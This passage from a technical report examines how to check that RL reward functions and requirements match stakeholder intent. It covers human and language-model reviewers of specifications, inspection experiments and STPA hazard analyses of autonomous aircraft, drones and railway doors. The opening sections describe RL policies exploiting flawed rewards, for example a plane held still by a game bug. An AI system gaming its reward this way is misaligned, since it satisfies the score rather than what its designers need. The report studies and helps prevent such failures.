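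Passing such checks once may not be enough. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) concludes from experiments on coding agents that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy becomes more capable. Coding differs from control, but the conclusion is consistent with the sudden failures Pan and colleagues saw in larger networks.

### What an exploited reward reveals

When a policy exploits its reward, developers get a useful recording of a run that scores well but that somebody dislikes. The next step is to compare the run with the written requirements. If a requirement limits journey times, the car that stops on the ramp violates it, so the reward is at fault and the requirements may be sound. If the only requirement is high average speed, the car complies, and the passengers' objection shows that the requirements are incomplete.

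Some exploits result from faults in the simulator instead. In the video game that Pan and colleagues used, some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game counted it as surviving. The program did not satisfy the domain assumption that planes keep moving, although the intended game did.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in reward design if the designer comes to understand the task differently by watching the policy, and changes the reward only to match that new understanding. Each such change reflects a need that the designer discovered late. With a log of these changes, an assessor could check that the requirements also include each of those needs.

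The absence of exploitation is much weaker evidence that the reward is right. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant exploits in the driving publications, and suspect that trial and error had removed the visible ones. Yet most of the rewards they could test still scored a crash above staying parked. The policies may not have been good enough at maximising reward to reveal the fault, like the small networks that merged as intended. Or the simulator may never have produced a situation that exposed it, as in CoinRun, where the policy looked perfect until someone moved the coin. People also notice exploitation only when they dislike what they see. If the reward and the requirements both omit a need, and the reviewers overlook it too, a policy can fail to meet it on every run without anyone calling it an exploit.

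Finding no conflict between the reward function and the requirements is more informative if developers have tried to find one. They can train a larger network for longer on the same reward, independently vary features that otherwise always occur together, and show the highest-scoring runs to people who did not write the requirements.

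## Experiments on people who check specifications

Most arguments for Intent depend on a person looking at a description of behaviour and agreeing with it. For example, a reviewer of the battery monitor confirms that every listed constraint has a requirement, a stakeholder chooses between two formulas for SR2 (the delivery vehicle's limit on time in unsafe zones), or someone watches a policy's highest-scoring runs and finds nothing wrong. This agreement is good evidence only if people usually notice when a description is wrong, and several experiments have measured how often they do.

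### Judging formulas for a game of capture the flag

Many researchers recommend temporal logic because they say people can read it and predict what an autonomous system will do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people other than their authors.

They then ran such a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw a grid with a game of capture the flag and an STL specification that restricted how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which stood still. The participant had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win, and could give one of three answers:

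- Valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- Invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- Invalid, because at least one plan that satisfies it loses.

The last answer describes a specification with the same kind of fault as SR2, which permits something the stakeholders want to prevent.

After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications. The average score was 13.6, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, which is more than the average participant scored. This comparison slightly understates how well participants did, because a participant who recognised an invalid specification but gave the wrong reason got no credit.

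Participants tended to approve the specifications they saw. They judged valid ones correctly more often than not, but were usually wrong when a specification allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. In a safety review, approving a bad specification is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, because it lets a hazard through instead of only wasting time.

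The experiment used three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. A reader of the English version still has to think through every plan that the specification permits. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect on accuracy either, although all the formulas were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

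Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A reviewer's confidence is therefore of little use to an assessor in judging whether the reviewer is right, and a reviewer's training is only a weak indicator.

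Siu and colleagues do not apply the 45% figure to real reviews. Their participants were new to the task and lost nothing by approving a bad specification, whereas an aerospace reviewer would know the system and take more time. But the experiment was easier than a review for Intent in one respect, because the participants knew exactly what counted as winning, while a reviewer of real requirements also has to find out what the stakeholders want.

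### Making reviewers show their work

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people judge a specification better if they have to work with it first. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player.

A control group judged whether each specification was valid without any extra steps. The other participants used "active learning", a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They had to draw three runs that satisfied the specification and won before calling it valid, or one run that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. For one of the two active-learning groups, software checked whether each run satisfied the specification.

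| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Active learning without feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The three groups did not differ significantly, but each had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

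The rise from 45% to 65% does not show progress, because Hurley and colleagues offered only two answers, valid and invalid, so guessing alone would score 50%. If participants either worked out the answer or guessed evenly among the options, they worked out about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. This correction is rough, because participants in the first experiment favoured "valid" when unsure. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up, which probably raised the average, and used longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols), which may have lowered it. They found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve may depend on how an experimenter sets the task.

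The runs that participants drew are more informative than the averages. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs did not satisfy the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than people who correctly rejected it. The approvers understood the formula well enough to draw three winning runs, but a specification that allows three winning runs may also allow a losing one. Some of those who correctly rejected the specification did so for the wrong reason, because they objected to a run that it actually forbade. An assessor who collects only verdicts would miss both mistakes. It takes little effort to ask each objector for a run that shows the problem and to check that run against the formula by computer.

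One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, and looked for a way it could do so within the rules. This is a better habit than looking for a plan that works. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to find such cases, or building tools that show runs that barely satisfy the formula, but they did not test either idea.

### How people misread temporal logic

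Some mistakes come from the logic itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, an older relative of STL that has the same "always" and "at some point" operators but no time limits or measured quantities. They questioned students in an applied logic course over three years, as well as 29 researchers who had encountered it before.

Students made mistakes in 23% to 24% of their answers when translating formulas into English, and researchers in 15%. Both groups did worse when translating English into formulas, with students getting 47% wrong and researchers 28%. The questions had exposed misunderstandings in an earlier round, so the error rate on ordinary formulas may be lower.

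The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose the delivery vehicle has to stop whenever a person is near, and an engineer writes

person → stop

without a G in front. The formula then applies only to the first time step. A vehicle that starts its mission alone satisfies it, even if it later drives at someone.

Many people also misunderstood "until". In standard temporal logic, "the vehicle stands still until the person leaves" also requires the person to leave eventually. If the person never leaves, the run violates the formula even if the vehicle never moves. Half of one class overlooked this condition. A stakeholder who makes the same mistake as the engineer will approve the formula, and both will believe that it records what they agreed.

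### Requirements in restricted English

Pattern languages, restricted forms of English such as NASA's FRETISH, are meant to avoid this problem. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether people's understanding of the sentences matches the meaning the software assigns them. They showed 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, a sentence and a diagram of one or more signals over time, and asked whether the behaviour in the diagram satisfied the sentence. There were 68 such questions.

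People with no training in the language answered 75% of questions correctly, and those with some training answered 79%, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would score 50%. Scores correlated strongly with experience in formal logic (0.65), but not significantly with experience in requirements engineering. This matters for approval because the people who review requirements are more likely to have experience in requirements engineering than in formal logic.

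The averages don't show how widely accuracy varied between phrases. Almost everyone understood "it is always the case that R holds". But for sentences containing "once R becomes satisfied", only 11% to 17% of answers were correct when R was already true at the start of the diagram. The software counts only a change from false to true as becoming satisfied, and most participants apparently assumed the change had happened just before the diagram began. For a controller, this case arises at startup, which specifications often leave out.

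A score so far below 50% cannot come from guessing. Most of these people shared one reading, and the software used another. A whole panel of reviewers could therefore approve such a requirement and all be wrong about what the software will check. Henkel and colleagues deliberately chose many difficult phrases, so a typical set of requirements should cause fewer mistakes. They also found that, because of an oversight in the language itself, "holds after at most" a given time means "holds from then on" in one pattern and "holds at least briefly" in another.

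### Reading the results of automatic checks

A model checker can find a conflict between requirements, but someone then has to understand its output. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) describes a survey of 41 engineers at the automotive supplier Bosch, all with some knowledge of formal methods. Of these, 73% found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent formal specifications.

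Thirteen engineers then took a practical test. They first received a model checker's raw output for a simple airbag system, and four identified all the inconsistent specifications. Next they watched a video about a tool that translates the specifications into near-English, names the conflicting components and highlights the step where the behaviour goes wrong. They then received the tool's explanation of a fault in a more complex power-steering system. Nine identified all the inconsistent specifications, and the other four found some of them.

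There was no control group, and everyone worked on the raw output first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The second system was harder, though, so practice is less likely to explain all of it. The English translation in the capture-the-flag experiment had not helped. The Bosch tool may have done better because it also directed readers to the fault, which saved them from searching every possible run for one. It can do this only for conflicts that a computer has already found. One of the surveyed safety engineers pointed out that making a flawed specification consistent brings no benefit.

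*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) proposes a loop in which users validate and correct a generated STL specification without reading its syntax. It treats accurate translation and a match with the user's intent as separate aims, because the user's original sentence may need revision.

### Inspecting requirements in ordinary language

Most requirements are still written as ordinary sentences. To measure how well people inspect them, researchers plant known faults in a requirements document and count how many the inspectors find.

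*N-Fold inspection* (Martin and Tsai) proposed giving the same document to several small teams that work independently. *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) tried this with nine teams. *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* (Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi) compared the results with those of its own experiments on two shorter documents, one for a costume shop's records and one for a missile launcher. The planted faults included missing functions, missing information and contradictions. All the inspectors were students, in teams of three.

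| Document and inspectors | Faults found by one team (average) | Faults found by all teams together |
|---|---|---|
| Railway control, final-year students | 35% | 78% (9 teams) |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 39% | 83% (7 teams) |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 36% | 76% (8 teams) |
| Missile launcher, first-year students | 20% | 59% (7 teams) |
| Costume shop, first-year students | 23% | 62% (8 teams) |

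A single team missed well over half of the faults, but different teams found different ones, so adding teams helped a great deal. Teams that had 40 minutes for the costume-shop document did about as well as teams that had 20, so more time did not help much.

Adding teams also has a limit. In one experiment, the seven teams together missed three of the 18 planted faults. Kantorowitz and colleagues estimate that final-year students would find at most about 80% of the faults, and first-year students about 60%, however many teams took part. An applicant who already has several reviewers with similar backgrounds may therefore gain more by adding one with different knowledge than by adding several more like them.

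Another way to get different results from reviewers is perspective-based reading, which gives each a different point of view. One reviewer might inspect the delivery vehicle's requirements as the tester who has to check them, and another as the operator who fetches a damaged vehicle. The second reviewer would probably ask about damage unrelated to the obstacle, which SR1 to SR3 do not cover.

The evidence that assigning perspectives to reviewers helps them find defects is mixed. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists a series of experiments in which this method beat other techniques, including one with 50 students and one with professional software developers. It also counts the work of Porter and colleagues, who used a related method, as favourable. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, they divided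 48 graduate students into sixteen teams and had some reviewers search systematically for particular classes of fault. However, *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) cites an experiment on software designs in which readers with a checklist found 70% of the defects and readers with assigned perspectives found 69%. It also cites two experiments in which checklists were no better than unguided reading of requirements. Assigned perspectives seem worth using, especially because they show whose needs the reviewers have considered, but an assessor should not assume that they raise the detection rate.

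These percentages cover only faults that an experimenter thought of. The experimenter plants a missing requirement by deleting a need that somebody has already recognised. The most troublesome gaps in a real project may be needs that nobody has recognised, and no experiment with planted faults can measure how often reviewers find those. The documents were also short, with two pages for the costume shop and 22 for the railway, and a student can keep all of a two-page document in mind. Professional reviewers have more experience and more time, but they face hundreds of interacting requirements, so it is hard to say whether their detection rate would be higher or lower.

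### Estimating the gaps that nobody found

When reviewers work independently, the overlap between their findings can indicate how many gaps remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 gaps and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's gaps. If the second reviewer also found half of all the gaps, then 15 is half of the total, and the total is 30. As a formula:

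estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both

Together the reviewers found 25 different gaps (20 + 15 − 10), so the estimate leaves 5 unfound.

The method assumes that a gap one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the requirements contain another 20 gaps that neither reviewer could notice, perhaps because both are software engineers and neither has recovered a damaged vehicle. The reviewers still find 20 and 15 gaps with 10 in common, and the estimate is still 30. But the true total is 50, so 25 gaps remain unfound instead of 5.

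The inspection experiments give an idea of how large the error might be. Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a simple model to their results. They ranked the faults from easiest to hardest and assumed that a team's chance of finding a fault falls in a straight line, from 90% for the easiest to zero four-fifths of the way down the list. No team ever finds the last fifth. They did not apply capture-recapture, but their model makes it possible to work out what would happen. In a document with 100 faults, each of two teams would find 36 on average, with 21.6 in common. The estimated total would be

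36 × 36 ÷ 21.6 = 60

Together, the two teams would have found about 50 faults. The estimate would be that 10 remained, when there were really about 50 left. Half of the 40 faults missing from the estimate are ones that no team could find. The other half are missing because both teams tend to find the same easy faults, which makes the overlap between their findings misleadingly large.

The estimate can also be too high. A tester and an operator who read the same requirements may find 20 and 15 gaps with only 5 in common, which gives an estimated total of 60. Assigning different perspectives to reviewers may therefore improve the review but inflate the estimate. False reports have a similar effect, because two reviewers seldom report the same nonexistent gap. An estimate that many gaps remain is usually a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate that few remain is weak evidence for Intent,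 particularly if the reviewers have similar backgrounds.

Applicants can also plant faults in their own document, as Kantorowitz and colleagues suggest for measuring inspectors' skill. If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, the estimated number of real faults is 20. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for needs that nobody has recognised. Even if the estimate is unreliable, reviewers who find few of the planted faults have shown that their approval of the real requirements deserves little weight.

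### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review requirements cheaply, so developers may be tempted to add one to the panel or replace the panel with it. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, without special training for the task, on two sets of requirements. One set came from a NASA challenge to design a robotic arm for the International Space Station. Experts judged the requirements against the quality criteria of INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, and the study compared each model's judgements with theirs over 100 runs.

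The best Anthropic model detected a median of 47% of the issues that the experts had identified, and wrongly raised an issue in 11% of cases. If experts would find issues in 20 of 100 cases, the model would flag about 9 of those 20 and miss the rest. It would also flag about 9 of the other 80, so about half of its warnings would be false.

The models did worst on the problems that matter most in a review for Intent. They almost always failed to notice when a requirement was unnecessary or incorrect, which depends more on engineering judgement than on wording. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. The test also seems to have scored each written requirement separately, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would notice a missing requirement.

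An experiment on a simpler task suggests that omissions are especially hard to repair. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on repairing lists of acceptable answers to 240 word problems. Some lists were complete, some had two wrong answers added, and some had two right answers deleted.

| Model size (parameters) | Wrong answers caught | Deleted answers restored | Needless additions per complete list |
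|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored the most deleted answers, but it also proposed more than five needless additions to each complete list, so it may have succeeded partly by suggesting a lot. These models date from 2024. The paper reports that omissions remain harder to catch than wrong answers after accounting for false alarms, even though a stronger reviewer with more information narrows the difference. A list of answers to a word problem is also much more limited than the needs of everyone affected by a control system.

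A high hit rate can be worthless without the false-alarm rate. *TVR* (2025) tested whether models could identify invalid links between automotive requirements. Each link records that a detailed requirement serves a more general one. Two of the models rejected 97% and 100% of the invalid links, but they also rejected more than 99% of the valid ones. An applicant who reports that a model found every planted gap should therefore also report how many gaps it flagged in requirements that had none.

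Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to independent reviews. Shefa and colleagues changed the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and the pattern of errors changed only modestly. They conclude that the errors are characteristic of the models and do not come mainly from chance. A hundred runs may therefore miss the same problems, and a capture-recapture estimate based on them would probably be much too low. Models from different developers, or a model and an experienced operator, are more likely to make different mistakes, though the study did not test such combinations.

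If a model also rewrites the requirements, it can introduce new gaps. *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) describes a system that asks questions about a program to find where its specification and code disagree, and then edits the specification. An expert who compared the results with the code confirmed 93 of 120 verdicts on the initial specification and 109 of 120 on the final one. But five of the 30 edits the expert checked added incorrect claims. The expert could check against the program's code, but no such reference exists for what stakeholders want.

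Automatic checks can still catch errors that people overlook. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes an evaluation in which such checks found five faulty specifications that human labellers had missed. People had labelled three of them wrongly, and copying errors had made the other two inconsistent. The checks can find such errors quickly because they compare a specification with test cases, but someone who knows what the user wants must confirm that the test cases are right.

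## Hazard analysis as a source of missing requirements

Hazard analysts can find needs that no document mentions, because they start from the harm that stakeholders want to avoid and work out what a controller must do, or must never do, to prevent it. Reviewers of a requirements document, by contrast, mostly check what it contains.

The desired behaviour includes the needs identified by the safety assessment, so the recorded requirements are incomplete if they leave a listed hazard unaddressed. They are also incomplete if the analysts overlook a hazard. Stakeholders can state a general need, such as that nobody be hurt, but they cannot list everything it implies for a machine they have never seen at work.

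### STPA on one command of the delivery vehicle

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. The example here applies STPA to the delivery vehicle's drive command, a pair of wheel speeds. The example's results are not from Imrie and colleagues, who used a different method.

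Analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders cannot accept. For the vehicle, these include injury to an operator, damaged goods and a failed delivery. Analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss, such as the vehicle moving while a person is handling it. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, check the hazards against the list of losses. If a hazard leads to no loss on the list, either it is not a hazard or a loss is missing.

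The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of the system. The policy sends wheel speeds to the motors and receives range sensor readings. An operator sends the vehicle out and fetches it if it breaks down. The policy receives no information about people, and the operator has no indication of what the policy is doing.

For each command in the diagram, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are cases where the command, or its absence, would lead to a hazard. STPA provides four prompts:

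| How a drive command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The policy does not give it when it is needed | The vehicle stands in an unsafe zone and does not drive out |
| The policy gives it when it should not | The wheels turn while an operator is lifting the vehicle |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The vehicle sets off before the operator has finished loading it |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The vehicle keeps pushing against an object it has hit |

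A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could happen. Suppose the vehicle hits the obstacle at step 50 and jams. The simulated trials ended at a collision, so the policy never trained on what happens next, but a real vehicle would still have 200 of its 250 units of energy. The policy keeps sending wheel speeds. The operator sees that the vehicle is not moving, assumes it is dead and pulls it free. The vehicle then drives into the operator's legs.

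The last step is to write constraints that prevent the scenario. One could require that the motors have no power from when an operator begins a recovery until the operator releases the vehicle. Another could require a light that shows whether the motors are live. SR1 to SR3 include neither constraint. The policy could not satisfy the first by itself, because none of its sensors detects people, so engineers would have to assign it to a switch. Analysts who looked only at the learned component would probably miss the first constraint.

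### The XQ-58A flight test

In July 2023, agents trained with deep reinforcement learning flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed military jet. Ryan Bowers of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron and John Thomas of MIT applied STPA before the flight, and *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* summarises the work. The agents received the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about objects outside it, and chose the throttle setting, the roll rate and the normal acceleration, which is how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes over. The developers had trained the agents in simulation, and the aircraft came from a separate development programme.

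The test already had three layers of protection. The aircraft clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range and disabled the agent if speed or altitude went out of bounds. The agent had learned to stay within the limits and would also disable itself if it exceeded them. Finally, a remote pilot could disable the agent at any time, and the test team had limits at which it would abort the test.

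The analysis took three sessions of four, five and two days, and the first two included training in the method. The analysts treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and did not try to explain it. They examined whether the protections could handle every situation the network might create.

The control structure had a test conductor at the top, who could start or abort each part of the test. The remote pilot, an operator for the agent, and the pilot of a crewed chase aircraft were below the conductor. The chase pilot reported weather and nearby traffic by voice. The agent sent its commands to the aircraft's flight computer, which contained the command limiters, the automatic disable function, and a scripted manoeuvre that levelled the aircraft before giving control to the remote pilot.

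MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* reproduces the original paper's abstract, which lists four critical findings. The first is that the limiters would not stop unsafe combinations of commands that were each within limits. Bowers and Thomas add that the limiters kept no history, so an agent could roll the aircraft left and right in growing swings without sending a forbidden command. They recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres, and the abstract reports that the team created new mitigations.

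The second finding concerned the automatic disable function. Engineers could not easily change its speed and altitude bounds to match the envelope, the range of conditions cleared for this test. Testers also could not try the function without flying the aircraft to its real limits. The test therefore needed a new envelope protection mechanism.

The handover between human and agent was more dangerous. The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control when it was. A pilot could, for example, leave the aircraft alone, believing that the agent was flying it. The abstract calls such scenarios potentially catastrophic, and Bowers and Thomas recommended indicating the agent's status unambiguously.

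The last finding was that the scripted levelling manoeuvre introduced unforeseen risks. The abstract does not describe them, but the control structure suggests that one was collision with a chase aircraft. The manoeuvre used airspeed, altitude, acceleration, roll and pitch, none of which would reveal another aircraft in the way.

All four findings are needs the design had not met, and at least the first and third look like missing requirements. A limiter that clips each command meets its specification, but nobody had specified that it must prevent dangerous sequences of commands. None of the findings is a requirement on the policy itself. Because the analysts assumed that the agent might do anything, they learned what its surroundings must do, and their results would still be useful if the developers retrained the agent. But the same assumption kept them from examining whether the agent's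 own specification was complete.

The changes also came late. Bowers and Thomas write that some problems needed "band-aids" because the design was already fixed, and that extra test procedures can reduce the risks but tend to be heavy-handed. These procedures also protect the aircraft only during testing. If an abort rule compensates for a weak limiter, the limiter will still be weak when the aircraft enters service and the rule no longer applies.

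The flight was a three-hour sortie over the Eglin range in Florida on 25 July, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. The laboratory adds that the algorithms had matured over millions of simulated hours and 10 flights on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Colonel Tucker Hamilton says in DVIDS's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* that the mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework" and that an agent solved a tactically relevant "challenge problem". The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie solves air combat challenge problem while under AI control* notes that the Air Force did not give details of the tasks.

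One successful flight shows that the arrangement could work, but it is weak evidence that the analysis was complete. A system that had an accident every 10 flying hours on average would still complete about three in four flights of this length safely.

### Safety constraints written before training

Analysts who start earlier can influence the reward function. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) reports an STPA of Have Leash, a planned flight test, carried out before the system was developed. A DRL controller would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A separate safety filter would alter the controller's commands when necessary to avoid collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range, and a safety pilot on board could take over.

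The analysts listed five losses and six hazards. They took three of the hazards from earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, and a fourth from an existing rule that an automatic recovery system must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. The last two hazards were new: losing the test data and failing to carry out the planned operations. Either would mean another flight and more risk to the pilots.

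During the work, Hobbs and colleagues noticed needs that did not fit the usual form of a safety constraint. For example, flying quickly through the leader's jet wash may be harmless, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Losing sight of the leader for a few seconds can also be safe. They called these needs soft safety constraints, meaning desirable conditions that the system does not strictly enforce, and wrote four of them for use in training:

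- Within 500 feet of the leader, the wingman's nose stays at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail.
- Within 500 feet, the wingman flies no higher than the leader, so that the safety pilot can see it.
- Between 100 and 300 feet, the wingman approaches smoothly, at less than 10 feet per second.
- The wingman stays 50 feet away from the path the leader has flown in the last 60 seconds, where the jet wash is.

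A developer would be unlikely to derive these requirements from a goal such as "join the formation without colliding". The requirements also show how a need can change between the analysis and the formula. The risk from jet wash depends on how long the aircraft stays in it, but the fourth constraint contains no duration. A penalty for each time step would penalise a longer stay more heavily, but it would not set a maximum duration. The formula for the third constraint contains the aircraft's relative speed but omits the limit of 10 feet per second, so a program that evaluated it would have nothing to compare the speed with.

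In Have Leash, the safety pilot watches for violations of these soft constraints. Without a pilot on board, somebody would have to decide which of them become firm limits and which the policy may trade against other goals.

### RL-STPA

STPA's control structure normally shows separate functions, such as navigation and obstacle avoidance. A DRL controller may combine them all in one network, which leaves analysts few separate functions to show. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) proposes three changes to the method for this case.

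First, the analysts divide the mission into subtasks. Developers still train one policy on the whole mission, but the analysts test it on each subtask separately and look for unsafe control actions. Second, they systematically disturb the simulation with sensor noise, delays, weak actuators, wind or fog to find out when those unsafe actions occur. Third, they use the results to change the reward function or the training conditions, then repeat the analysis.

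Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a small simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. The operating requirements are that it fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The three subtasks are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the policy on the full mission for 20 million time steps but present results only for obstacle avoidance, so the example provides no evidence about landing.

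With one tree in the way, the drone's success rate depended strongly on the wind:

| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

A cluster of three trees reduced the rate to 90% even without wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced most failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too strong or too weak. They concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles were like those in training.

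That conclusion is too strong. In the same paper, they report that the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the single tree in calm air. They counted those runs as successes because the drone got past the tree, so a success rate of 100% does not mean that the drone met its requirements. (*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, an earlier set of slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), describes the separation as maintained in this condition, which contradicts the paper if both refer to the same runs.) The samples are also small. The team ran 20 trials of the calm condition, and success in all of them is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

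RL-STPA's findings are of several kinds, and only some of them bear on Intent:

| Finding | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The drone flew too close to the tree | The policy failed to meet an existing requirement |
| The team had to add a stronger penalty for flying too close | The reward function did not agree with that requirement |
| Performance fell sharply above 4.5 metres per second of wind | The operating requirements had no wind limit |
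| Performance fell with a cluster of trees | The operating requirements did not specify which obstacles to expect |
| The drone might swerve when no obstacle is present | No stated constraint covers unnecessary manoeuvres |

The last row comes from working through STPA's four prompts, not from a test. The second row is less surprising because the team derived the reward function from two published studies of drone landing, not from the requirements.

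The wind limit fills a gap in the requirements, but it describes what the policy can do, and customers may need deliveries on windier days. According to the slides, the success rate rose from 55% to 95% after the team added wind to the training, so repeating the analysis could produce a higher limit even though nothing about the forest or the customers had changed. An assessor should treat such a limit as a proposal to put to the stakeholders. If they need the drone to fly in stronger wind, the developers have to improve the policy, and writing the limit into the specification would only hide that the policy doesn't meet their needs.

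Senczyszyn and colleagues list quantitative measures of coverage among the benefits of RL-STPA but report no coverage figure for their drone example. They describe coverage-guided testing as a search over a grid of disturbances that takes more samples in the regions that matter most. Their list of disturbances has eight dimensions, including wind, fog and sensor delay. With five levels of each, the full grid would have 390,625 combinations, and testing each combination 20 times would take about 7.8 million runs. The example varied only wind and the arrangement of trees.

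Even a complete grid would measure coverage only of the disturbances somebody listed. If the list omits hikers, testing every combination of wind and fog will not show how the drone behaves near them. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario and that it relies on experts to choose the subtasks.

### Training an agent to find loss scenarios

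A method with a similar name uses reinforcement learning as a tool for the analyst. In *STPA-RL*, Chang, Kwon and Kwon (2024) analysed the controller of platform screen doors, which separate passengers from the track at a railway station. They carried out the first three stages of STPA by hand and identified four hazards and 11 unsafe control actions. They then built a simulation from the results and trained an agent to open and close the doors, with a reward for each safe action. Whenever the agent made a mistake that led to a hazard, the program saved the preceding steps as a loss scenario.

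This produced 38 loss scenarios and a count of how often each hazard occurred. The most frequent hazard, at 38%, was the door not closing when the train was ready to leave. That differs from a simple count of the hazardous cases, most of which involve closing the door on a person or object. Chang and colleagues suggest using the frequencies to decide which hazards to deal with first. But the frequencies depend on which mistakes this agent still made after training and how often the simulation placed an obstacle in the doorway. Without data from real stations, they don't show how often passengers would be in danger.

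The model is also small enough to check by hand. It has 48 cases, from four door positions, three train states, two obstacle sensor states and two actions (opening or closing the door). Learning would be more useful in a system with too many cases to list.

A reviewer can find a fault in this study's reward function by reading it. One safety constraint requires the door to stay closed while the train is moving, but the agent receives a reward for opening the door whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, even if the train is moving. Several of the published scenarios include this as a safe step. In one, a moving train's platform door opens because of an obstacle, and the program records a hazard only when the obstacle disappears and the door continues to open.

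The fault reflects a real conflict between constraints. If an object is in a half-closed door and the train starts to move, closing the door breaks one constraint and opening it breaks another. Stopping the train would be sensible, but the door controller has no command for that. The specification therefore needs a requirement on another part of the railway. The program could not detect the need for this requirement, because its designers had already labelled one of the two door commands as safe in every case.

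RL-STPA and STPA-RL are therefore useful at different stages. RL-STPA examines a trained DRL controller and can expose requirements that its developers forgot. STPA-RL searches for ways to reach hazards that people have already listed, so it can add scenarios and suggest constraints against them, but it will not identify new hazards.

### Comparisons with older methods

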